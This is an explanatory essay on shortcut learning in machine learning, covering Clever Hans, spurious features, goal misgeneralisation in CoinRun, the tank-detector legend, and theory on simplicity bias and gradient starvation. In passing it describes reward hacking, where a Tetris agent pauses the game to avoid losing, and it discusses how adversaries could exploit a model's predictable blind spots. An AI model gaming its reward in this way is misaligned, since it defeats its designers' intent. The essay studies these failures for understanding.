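# Shortcuts in machine learning: whether blind spots can be predicted and exploited

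## The argument and the background it needs

Shortcut learning is a common way for a machine-learning system to succeed for the wrong reason. The system learns to answer a question from examples, but relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in those examples. It does well while the feature and the right answer occur together and fails when they don't. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many seemingly unrelated failures are symptoms of this one problem. If so, the failures follow a pattern that people can use. Engineers could predict a system's blind spots, which are describable classes of inputs on which it reliably errs although it does well overall. Attackers could predict them too, and use such inputs to make the system fail.

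### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited free of charge in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions mostly by tapping a forefoot, and seemed able to add, read, spell, work out the weekday of a date and find the wrong note in a chord. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick seem unlikely. That September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no trickery, and many people concluded that the horse could think.

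The psychologist Oskar Pfungst carried out the decisive experiments in October and November 1904 and published them in German in 1907. *Clever Hans*, the English edition (Pfungst, 1911), describes the main test, which put the same kinds of question to the horse when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. A horse that can read numbers should do equally well in both cases. Shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When Pfungst repeated the sums with questioners who knew the result, Hans got 29 of 31.

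So Hans was picking up some signal from the questioner. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but held still until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen times.

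Pfungst also offered a partly conjectural explanation of how the horse learned to rely on his teacher's movements. Von Osten meant to reward arithmetic, and gave Hans a bit of bread or carrot whenever he stopped at the right tap. The wooden pins, counting balls and number words changed from one exercise to the next, but von Osten made the small movement every time, so Hans could earn the reward just by watching him.

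Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name for models that behave in this way, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. One of the best-known cases happens to involve pictures of horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, carried a watermark in the lower left corner, and according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) a classifier had learned to look for the watermark and failed once researchers removed it. The organisers and entrants of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the watermark for years, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds. (An even more popular story, about a system that was supposed to detect tanks and learned to detect snow or trees, is on weaker ground: *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that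 its historical details are shaky.)

### Training and testing a model

How could a flaw like the watermark get past everyone? The answer lies in the way developers train and test models.

A model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. Its developers collect examples, each of them an input x, such as a photograph, together with the right answer y, such as "cow". They choose a loss function ℓ, which puts a figure on how wrong an answer is. A program then adjusts the numbers little by little so as to bring down the average loss over all n examples:

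training error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to the i-th example, and no part of the formula describes how the model reaches that answer. A feature is any property of an input that a system can use to reach its answer. A core feature is one that the task itself ties to the answer, as the shape of a cow is tied to "cow". The formula does not distinguish core features from accidental ones. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that, as a result, ordinary training will prioritize an accidental feature when it is closely associated with the answer and easier to learn than the core feature.

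A low training error is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data, because a flexible enough model can memorise its examples. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students preparing for an exam from old papers. One has memorised every past answer, and scores 100% if the examiners reuse old questions but may fail on new ones. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores about 90% either way. The examiners can tell which student is which only by asking new questions. Developers therefore keep a random part of their data out of training and test the finished model on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

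There are two good reasons for testing a model on the same kind of data it was trained on. The first is historical. DARPA, the American military research agency, had funded decades of grand promises about machine vision and translation, and in the late 1980s it began to insist on shared datasets and held-out scoring so that it could tell whether anyone was making progress. The second is statistical. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions under which a test score can be trusted as an estimate of the model's expected error, which is its average error over everything the same source of data would ever produce. The test examples must have had no influence on the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them. A random split largely meets the first two conditions. The score then supports a claim about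 that source, but concluding that the model can "recognise animals" requires further assumptions, which need separate arguments.

Geirhos and colleagues show the gap with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions. It had been going by position, and the ordinary test could not reveal this because position and shape gave the same answer in every picture.

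If two rules, one using the core feature and one using its companion, disagree on a fraction ε of the inputs from a source, their accuracies on that source differ by at most ε. For example, if one photograph in two hundred shows a cow without grass or grass without a cow, the grass rule's accuracy is at most half a percentage point lower than the cow rule's, or about five pictures in a test of a thousand. If no photograph does, no test drawn from that source can distinguish the rules, however large it is.

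This happens outside toy examples too. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way of training several models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cut the speech out of clinical recordings and found that a classifier could often do as well on the silences as on the whole recording. On one small collection of recordings of people with and without the speech disorder dysarthria, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on silence and 0.87 on full audio. The effect was uneven. On smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the same method dropped from 0.74 on full audio to 0.46 on silence.

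### Cows on grass, cows on a beach

To catch a rule of this kind, a tester needs inputs that contain either the core feature or its companion, but not both. Most photographs of cows show them on pasture. For a model trained on such photographs, a picture of a cow on a beach is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that was rare or absent in training. If the whole mix of inputs changes, for example because the model's users live by the sea, the change is called a distribution shift. Statisticians write P for the distribution that supplied the training data and Q for the one that supplies the model's inputs in use. A held-out test measures performance on P, so it supports conclusions about performance on Q only if the two are the same or if some further assumption is made about how they are related.

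The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-recognition service on three photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the sea, the closest label was "mammal".

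Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports a larger test. The researchers took pictures from twenty automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, trained a classifier on images from ten of the sites, and tested it both there and at nine others. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the region and the species were the same and the mix of species was similar. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures down to the animal, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, so it was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Some background remains inside a crop, and lighting and camera type also vary between sites, so the experiment shows that the classifier depended on something local but not how much of that was scenery.

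### The argument in five premises

The reasoning from such failures to blind spots that an attacker can use has several steps, and people who write about AI often take only one or two of them at a time. What follows is a reconstruction of the whole, the pattern-of-failure argument:

1. Reliance. Trained systems often use features that predict the answer only under training conditions.
2. Diagnosis. Their errors reveal which features these are.
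3. Prediction. Knowing the feature tells us where the system will fail.
4. Exploitation. An adversary, someone who chooses inputs in order to make the system fail, can find and produce such inputs and gain by it.
5. Persistence. Developers cannot cheaply remove the weakness.

Hans fits most of the scheme surprisingly well. He relied on a movement of his questioner's head. His errors supplied only part of the diagnosis. Pfungst could conclude from the failures with blinders that the horse needed to see some sign, but he discovered the movement itself by watching von Osten. If the cue is a small movement, the horse should do worse at a distance and in poor light. Pfungst recorded both effects, finding that the answers grew worse towards evening and that none was right beyond four and a half metres. The fourteen taps for three plus four are an example of exploitation, though without any gain.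 Hans even showed something like persistence. Von Osten knew that if he asked for seven and stood up straight at five, the horse would stop at five. He took this for a whim that he could train away, and eventually resigned himself to it.

But Pfungst's diagnosis could easily have gone wrong, even though he had only one horse to study, weeks of access and control over the conditions. Von Osten believed that Hans was responding to sound, and had run experiments that seemed to confirm it. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials in which von Osten thought he had blocked the horse's hearing, and none wrong in 28 trials in which he thought he had left it open. When Pfungst repeated these trials, Hans gave correct answers even with his hearing supposedly blocked. The horse's errors were also misleading. Hans was often off by one, as a child who miscounts would be, but this happened because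 the questioner moved a moment too early or too late.

The first premise has the broadest support in writing about AI, and the evidence is not limited to old image classifiers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that red herrings sharply reduce language models' accuracy on a graduate economics exam. The step to exploitation is just as familiar. An opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh goes directly from AI's limitations to the "bad actors" who would use them, and one of its examples is graffiti on a road sign that fools a driverless car. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reason from a weakness in a game-playing program to the safety of AI systems in general, and Gleave has said in Scientific American that such weaknesses will be difficult to remove. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023)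 goes further and raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems cannot be made robust against adversaries. The fifth premise claims less than this, since it is only about cost.

One can accept the early premises and reject the later ones. A hospital may find that its scan-reading model relies on a mark left by its own scanner, and so accept reliance and diagnosis, but see no way for an outsider to exploit this. Someone else may accept that models take shortcuts but doubt that anyone can tell which ones from the models' errors, since several different features can produce the same mistakes. The later premises also do not always depend on the earlier ones. Exploitation could be possible even where diagnosis and prediction fail, because an adversary who can try thousands of inputs may find one that works without learning which feature is responsible.

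The middle of the argument is also in some tension with its end. If the model's errors can be used to identify the feature, the developer can use them too, and can then collect pictures of cows on beaches and train on those. The better diagnosis and prediction work, the more the fifth premise needs a reason why the repair would be difficult. For instance, there may be too many such features to deal with one by one, or a model that can no longer use one shortcut may learn another.

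## What counts as a shortcut

To check the first premise of the pattern-of-failure argument, researchers need a way to tell shortcuts from sound rules. They have proposed several, but these do not always classify the same rules as shortcuts.

### Two definitions

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by which tests it passes and fails. In their example of stars and moons, the rule "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails on the training pictures, because moons contain white pixels too. Other rules get the training pictures right but fail on new pictures made in the same way. A shortcut gets both sets right and fails only on pictures that differ systematically from the training ones but on which the intended rule would still work. Classifying by position is a shortcut in this sense. Counting white pixels would be another, because it would fail if the stars and moons varied in size.

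The condition about the intended rule excludes failures on inputs that have no right answer. For example, a model trained on photographs gives useless answers for white noise, but we can't tell from those answers whether it learned a shortcut. The condition is also the weak point of the definition, because someone has to decide what the intended rule is. Geirhos and colleagues admit that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that people mostly cannot write the rule down for complex problems.

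Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a formula instead. Their running example is a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and the colour of the digit, red or green, serves as the shortcut. To compare two features α and β of this kind, take all pairs of images that differ in α but not in β, and compute

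S(α) = (share of pairs to which the model gives the same answer) − (share of pairs for which the same answer is correct)

The next step repeats this for the pairs that differ in β but not in α. For this model, α is a shortcut relative to β if S(α) < S(β), and the strength of the bias is (S(β) − S(α))/2, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model classifies digits by colour alone. It gives different answers for a red 3 and a green 3, although the correct answer is the same for both, so S(colour) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a red 3 and a red 8, although the correct answers differ, so S(digit) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the highest possible value. For a model that uses only the digit, S(colour), S(digit) and the bias are all 0.

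Li and colleagues informally describe a shortcut as a feature that is easy to learn but misleading. Their network did learn the colour early and the digit only later, as expected from simplicity bias, the tendency of training to pick up easily learned features first. But their formula leaves out ease of learning and measures only how much the model's reliance on each feature misleads it. Unlike the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, it quantifies this reliance for a particular model. The same feature can be a shortcut for one model and harmless in another.

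The formula gives sensible results only under the strong assumption that some core feature agrees with the correct answer on every input. Even then it is very broad, since Li and colleagues prove that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to the core feature. This is because any two-valued property of an image can serve as a feature, including "this model answers 0–4". If the model has an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers, that property meets the condition. A model that misreads a few smudged digits therefore has a shortcut in the formal sense, although nobody could use it to predict the next mistake. The formula is useful for measuring reliance on a feature that someone already suspects. For predicting blind spots, the feature also has to be one that people can describe beforehand.

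### Overfitting, leakage and other neighbours

Overfitting is the easiest problem to separate from shortcut learning, because an ordinary held-out test exposes it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that large image networks can memorise completely random labels without error, but this does not help the networks predict the random label of a new image.

Data leakage differs from a shortcut in that it makes the held-out test unreliable, whereas a shortcut can leave the test score accurate for data of the same kind. Leakage occurs when the model receives information it would not have in real use, for instance when the same patient appears in both the training data and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also examined research on predicting civil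 wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. All of these claims failed because of leakage, and the complex models were not substantively better.

Two things are confounded when a third causes both, whether or not a model is involved. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Confounding gives a model the opportunity to take a shortcut, but whether taking it is a mistake is a separate question.

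Social bias and shortcut learning only partly overlap. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past hiring decisions and favoured men. Geirhos and colleagues say that removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Whether gender was a shortcut depends on the intended rule. It was one if the tool was meant to choose the people who would do the job well. But if the tool was meant to choose the people Amazon's recruiters would have chosen, it may have learned that rule fairly accurately, and the injustice lay in the past decisions. Geirhos and colleagues say that shortcuts account for some but not all unfair decisions by algorithms.

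They also count reward hacking as shortcut learning, which is more doubtful. Reward hacking happens when a system that learns by collecting rewards collects them in a way its designers did not want. One program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. The fault was in what the designers had rewarded, and it appears without any change of circumstances, since pausing works just as well in a familiar game of Tetris as in an unfamiliar one.

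### CoinRun

An agent can also fail when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that act capably in new surroundings but earn little reward, because their behaviour fits a different goal from the one rewarded in training. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

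Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so going for the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, just as shape and position gave the same answer for the stars and moons. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

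Success rates can mislead because a player running to the right hits many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a player that couldn't see the coin. Their agent did better than that player, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

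This is the same problem as shortcut learning, and Langosco and colleagues draw the parallel. They also had the same difficulty identifying exactly which rule the agent had learned. Either running to the right or running towards a tall wall could explain the failures, and they needed further experiments to support the first explanation over the second.

The shortcut in CoinRun was surprisingly easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A shortcut in a maze game was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until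 the region was quite large. In both games, the researchers already knew that location was what they needed to vary.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the idea to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In the training scenes, an irrelevant visual cue correlates with the instruction. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B. The "shortcut rate" is the share of unfamiliar trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. This distinguishes a robot that attempts the wrong task from one that attempts the right task and fails.

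### Reliable correlates and unstated rules

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in use. By this definition, a model that predicts tides from the brightness of the night is not taking a shortcut as long as brightness keeps adding information in use, even though brightness only accompanies the tides. The model would still be easy to fool with a floodlight. A feature that is not spurious by this definition can still be exploited, because an adversary can break a correlation that always holds in ordinary use.

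Such features may be quite common. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features by what is known about their causal relationship to the outcome. For example, they counted education and past smoking as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They trained models on some groups of people or places and tested them on others. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both on familiar groups and on new ones. Adding effects of the condition to a model that used only its causes also improved accuracy on new groups.

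Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the datasets gave causal models little chance to outperform the others. In the three datasets they examined most closely, many of the supposed causes were among the features whose link to the answer changed most between groups, while the links of many other features hardly changed. They also generated data in which the answer depended on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features did better when the non-causal links stayed as they were in training, but the causal model did better when those links were reversed. Nastl and Hardt had similarly found, in their own artificial data, that causal features did better only after a strong shift. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a non-causal feature will not necessarily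 fail, and predicting whether it will requires knowing which links will change.

A model can predict an outcome from something that doesn't cause it without taking a shortcut. An insurer estimating how many customers have diabetes can use high blood pressure without knowing which causes which. A health ministry that wants to prevent diabetes needs to know, because treating an effect does not remove its cause. If the ministry treats blood pressure because of the insurer's model and diabetes does not decline, the error is the ministry's, for drawing a causal conclusion that a prediction cannot support.

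The definitions work least well when nobody has stated the intended rule. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either rule, "go to yellow things" or "go to lines", would have earned the reward in training, and the researchers say only that choosing the gem is a failure if the agent was meant to collect lines.

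The same question is less obvious in photographs. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, of a person proudly holding up a freshly caught fish. The label is "tench", the name of the fish, and the possible labels include "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person". The person is irrelevant background if the task is to recognise fish, but presumably mattered as much as the fish to whoever took the photograph.

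One could call a feature a shortcut if people wouldn't use it for the same task. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so Geirhos and colleagues apply this standard to a network that classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. But they add that in medicine we may want a model to do better than people, in which case a feature that no doctor uses might be a discovery.

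### Data, model or purpose

Bell and Wang looked at how researchers use the word "spurious" in 287 machine learning papers. In 44% of the papers, a spurious correlation was one that does not generalise to new data. In 36% it was one irrelevant to the task, in 28% a harmful one, and in 18% one that a human would not use (a paper could fall into several categories). Only 4% used the statistician's definition, by which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what developers or users want.

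For any correlation, one can imagine a dataset in which it is absent, so if "spurious" meant "fails somewhere", every correlation would be spurious. Researchers therefore have to say where they expect a correlation to hold, but according to Bell and Wang, they rarely do.

Whether a model is using a shortcut is a question of fact, even though the answer depends on the model's purpose. Cows and grass appear together in a collection of photographs, and whether a model relies on the grass can be tested. The purpose determines which answers are right and where the model has to give them. Once someone has decided those things, people with different aims can agree on whether the grass rule fails under those conditions. The pattern-of-failure argument depends only on that question having a factual answer. But a claim that a model "relies on spurious features" is incomplete without the task and the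 conditions of use.

### The tank detector

An example of a shortcut should also name a real model. In the most popular story about shortcuts, the American army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It works on the training photographs and on others held back for testing, but fails on a fresh set. Then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

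That is roughly how the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in 1992. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which agree on little. In many, the photos of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the photos of empty woods on sunny ones. In others, the network learned the time of day from the shadows, or detected a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, depending on the version. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment.

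Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the army in the early 1960s, and published a paper in 1964. Neither the paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. The method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and the team had considered ways to remove differences in brightness in its preliminary studies. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, after a talk on detecting tanks about fifty years earlier, he had suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay's guess is that people repeated this suggestion until they reported it as a finding. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's project.

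The tank story still circulates despite the doubts about it. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, introduces it with "legend has it" but still uses it as the classic example of a spurious correlation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry for it titled *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, which includes the debunking essay as one of its reports.

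Real experiments have also been misreported. Another popular example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers trained it badly on purpose, to find out whether people would notice, but later writers have presented the flaw as an accident. Even Bell and Wang, who are careful about words, credit Beery and colleagues with a classifier that mistakes cows for camels against a yellow background. That study had no camels, and its cows stood on a pasture and by the sea.

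Such stories can illustrate what a shortcut is, but they cannot show how often models take one or how much harm it does. That requires records of what the system learned from and how it performed when the two features did not appear together. Testing the system on a few photographs of tanks under a cloudy sky would have answered Fredkin's question, but there is no record that anyone did so.

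## Why training favours shortcuts

A trained model may rely on a shortcut because the shortcut is the better predictor in the training data. It may also do so because the training procedure favours features that are easier to learn, even when a harder feature is at least as accurate. The difference matters for the persistence premise because developers can remove a shortcut's accuracy advantage by collecting better data, but the shortcut may still be easier to learn.

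### A shortcut that predicts better

Suppose a task has two possible answers, +1 and −1, which are equally common. A shortcut s and a core feature c also take the values +1 and −1. In the training data the shortcut matches the right answer 95% of the time and the core feature 90% of the time, and for a given answer their mistakes are independent. A thousand training examples should then divide roughly like this:

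| | Core feature right | Core feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut right | 855 | 95 |
| Shortcut wrong | 45 | 5 |

The features disagree in 140 examples. The shortcut is right in 95 of these and the core feature in 45, so it is best to follow the shortcut whenever they disagree. The usual formula for combining independent pieces of evidence gives the same result. It weights a feature that is right with probability p by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

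shortcut: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

core feature: ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20

The best predictor outputs the sign of 2.94s + 2.20c, where s is the shortcut and c is the core feature. The shortcut has the larger weight, so it always determines the prediction. The core feature affects only how confident the predictor should be, which is about 99% when the features agree and 68% when they disagree.

This predictor is right 95% of the time in training, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. If the shortcut matches the answer only 5% of the time in use, the predictor's accuracy drops to 5%, while the core feature alone still scores 90%. The training procedure has not made a mistake, since no rule based on these two features does better on the training data. To avoid the shortcut, a developer would have to know from some other source that its link to the answer is unreliable.

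*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports an experiment with the coloured digits that comes close to this example. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. The network reached 91.1% accuracy in training but only 23.7% on test images in which colour matched the label 10% of the time. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test. The first network used shape a little, since using colour alone would have given about 10%.

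### The easier of two perfect features

In the second example, both features are always right in training, but the shortcut is larger. If the right answer is y, the input contains the numbers 3y (the shortcut) and y (the core feature). A linear classifier multiplies each number by an adjustable weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total:

score = w_s · 3y + w_c · y

Multiplying the score by y gives the margin m, which is positive when the answer is right. Because y² = 1, the margin is the same for every training example:

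m = 3w_s + w_c

A common loss function for such a classifier is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin grows. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the loss. Here a step of size η makes these changes:

w_s increases by 3ηg

w_c increases by ηg

where g = 1/(1 + e^m)

The factor g is the same in both lines and both weights start at zero, so w_s is three times w_c after any number of steps. With η = 0.1, w_s and w_c are 0.15 and 0.05 after one step and about 0.263 and 0.088 after two. The shortcut feature is also three times as large as the core feature, so if the core feature contributes k to the margin, the shortcut contributes 3 × 3k = 9k.

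If the shortcut reverses, the margin becomes −9k + k = −8k, and every answer is wrong. A classifier that used only the core feature would have made no mistakes before or after the reversal. A shortcut of size a contributes a² times as much as the core feature, so any size above 1 leads to the same total failure. In a photograph, size can mean area, since nine pixels that all carry the shortcut have the same effect as one pixel with three times the value. This may be one reason why backgrounds make such good shortcuts.

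The two causes can also work together. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a perfect core feature of size β_c and a shortcut of size β_s that matches the answer in a share α of the examples. Its condition for the model to favour the shortcut is

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The two sides are proportional to how fast the weights start to grow from zero. For a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the shortcut need only be about 1.11 times as large as the core feature. In experiments with artificial data, the model's behaviour changed where the condition predicted.

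In principle, a classifier that learns the shortcut first can still switch to the core feature. If the second example included a few training inputs on which the shortcut was wrong, and training went on long enough, the classifier would make this switch because only the core feature fits all the examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show why this may not happen in practice. They gave a linear model a perfect core feature of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Even 50,000 passes through the training data did not raise that accuracy above chance.

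The model could also deal with the exceptions by memorising their noise. Gradient descent with this loss tends towards the smallest weights that fit every training example by at least a given margin. A small weight on the large shortcut was enough for about 900 examples, which left only the hundred or so exceptions to memorise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens in linear models if the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large and there are enough noise features. It can happen even when the model does not have more adjustable numbers than examples, a condition other researchers had blamed for shortcut learning.

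### Simplicity bias

Simplicity, like size, makes a feature easier to learn. Many researchers had seen simplicity bias as a strength, since it could explain why large networks do not just memorise their data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that the same bias could explain why networks are so fragile. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest kind of feature needs one piece, and a feature along which positive and negative examples alternate in five bands needs four.

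In one experiment, each picture consisted of a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. Swapping the photographs at random didn't change their answers, but swapping the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. The networks ignored the photographs even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, a network again relied on the simple feature and ignored the rest.

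The networks relied on the simple feature even when this lowered their accuracy on familiar data. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% predictive and kept several complex features that were each 100% predictive. The networks scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature. Unlike in the first worked example, the data here favoured the complex features, but training still led to the simple one.

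The proof that accompanies these experiments is much narrower than the experiments themselves, applying only to networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) trained on a simplified artificial dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) treated the problem more rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, but also only for networks of this kind. They observe that earlier studies used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature.

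Simplicity bias may also be less extreme in ordinary data, where a simple feature rarely covers every case. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks still used complex features when the simple ones were predictive only for particular subgroups. It compares the result to a decision tree with several levels, whereas extreme simplicity bias would correspond to a tree with one level.

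"Simple" also means different things to different researchers. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, reports that some mean networks learn the average differences between classes before subtler statistical patterns, while others mean they learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper also mentions a rival explanation, that networks learn whatever patterns are most frequent in the data, and simple patterns happen to be frequent. The stacked pictures do not rule this out. Every picture contained a digit and a vehicle, but two handwritten zeros look much more alike than two photographs of cars, so the digit patterns may have recurred more often.

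*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats the choice of a feature as a data compression problem. A learner has to record a rule and the examples that the rule gets wrong, and the best rule makes the total shortest. Suppose a perfect rule takes 500 bits more to write down than one that is right 95% of the time. Correcting the simpler rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives a shorter total after roughly 1,750 examples. This suggests that more data can move a model away from a shortcut, and in tests on a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. But if the simple rule has no exceptions in the training data, it needs no corrections, and more data of the same kind will not help. More data can even do harm if the complex feature is the unreliable one.

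### Gradient starvation

One reason networks don't learn the harder feature after they have learned the easy one is that the weight updates become too small. In the second worked example, every update contains the factor g, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. On its own, the core feature would need a weight of 5 to produce a margin of 5. With the shortcut, it needs a weight of only 0.5, because the shortcut supplies nine tenths of the margin. From then on, g is below 0.01, so both weights hardly change.

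This effect is called gradient starvation, a term coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). That paper considered a class in which every example had one feature and only some also had a second. Neither feature appeared in the other class, so either one was enough to identify the class. But the network would not confidently recognise an example that had only the rarer feature.

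*Gradient Starvation* defines the idea precisely: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper illustrates the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position. The paper also proves that starvation occurs for two interacting features in a linearised network, an approximation in which the output depends linearly on the adjustable numbers.

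Starvation can help if the dominant feature remains reliable in use, because it can keep a network from learning accidental details that would lead to overfitting. The paper borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book would learn to follow the arrows. This does no harm as long as the arrows are there, but the network would never learn chess, because it would not need to learn chess to predict the moves.

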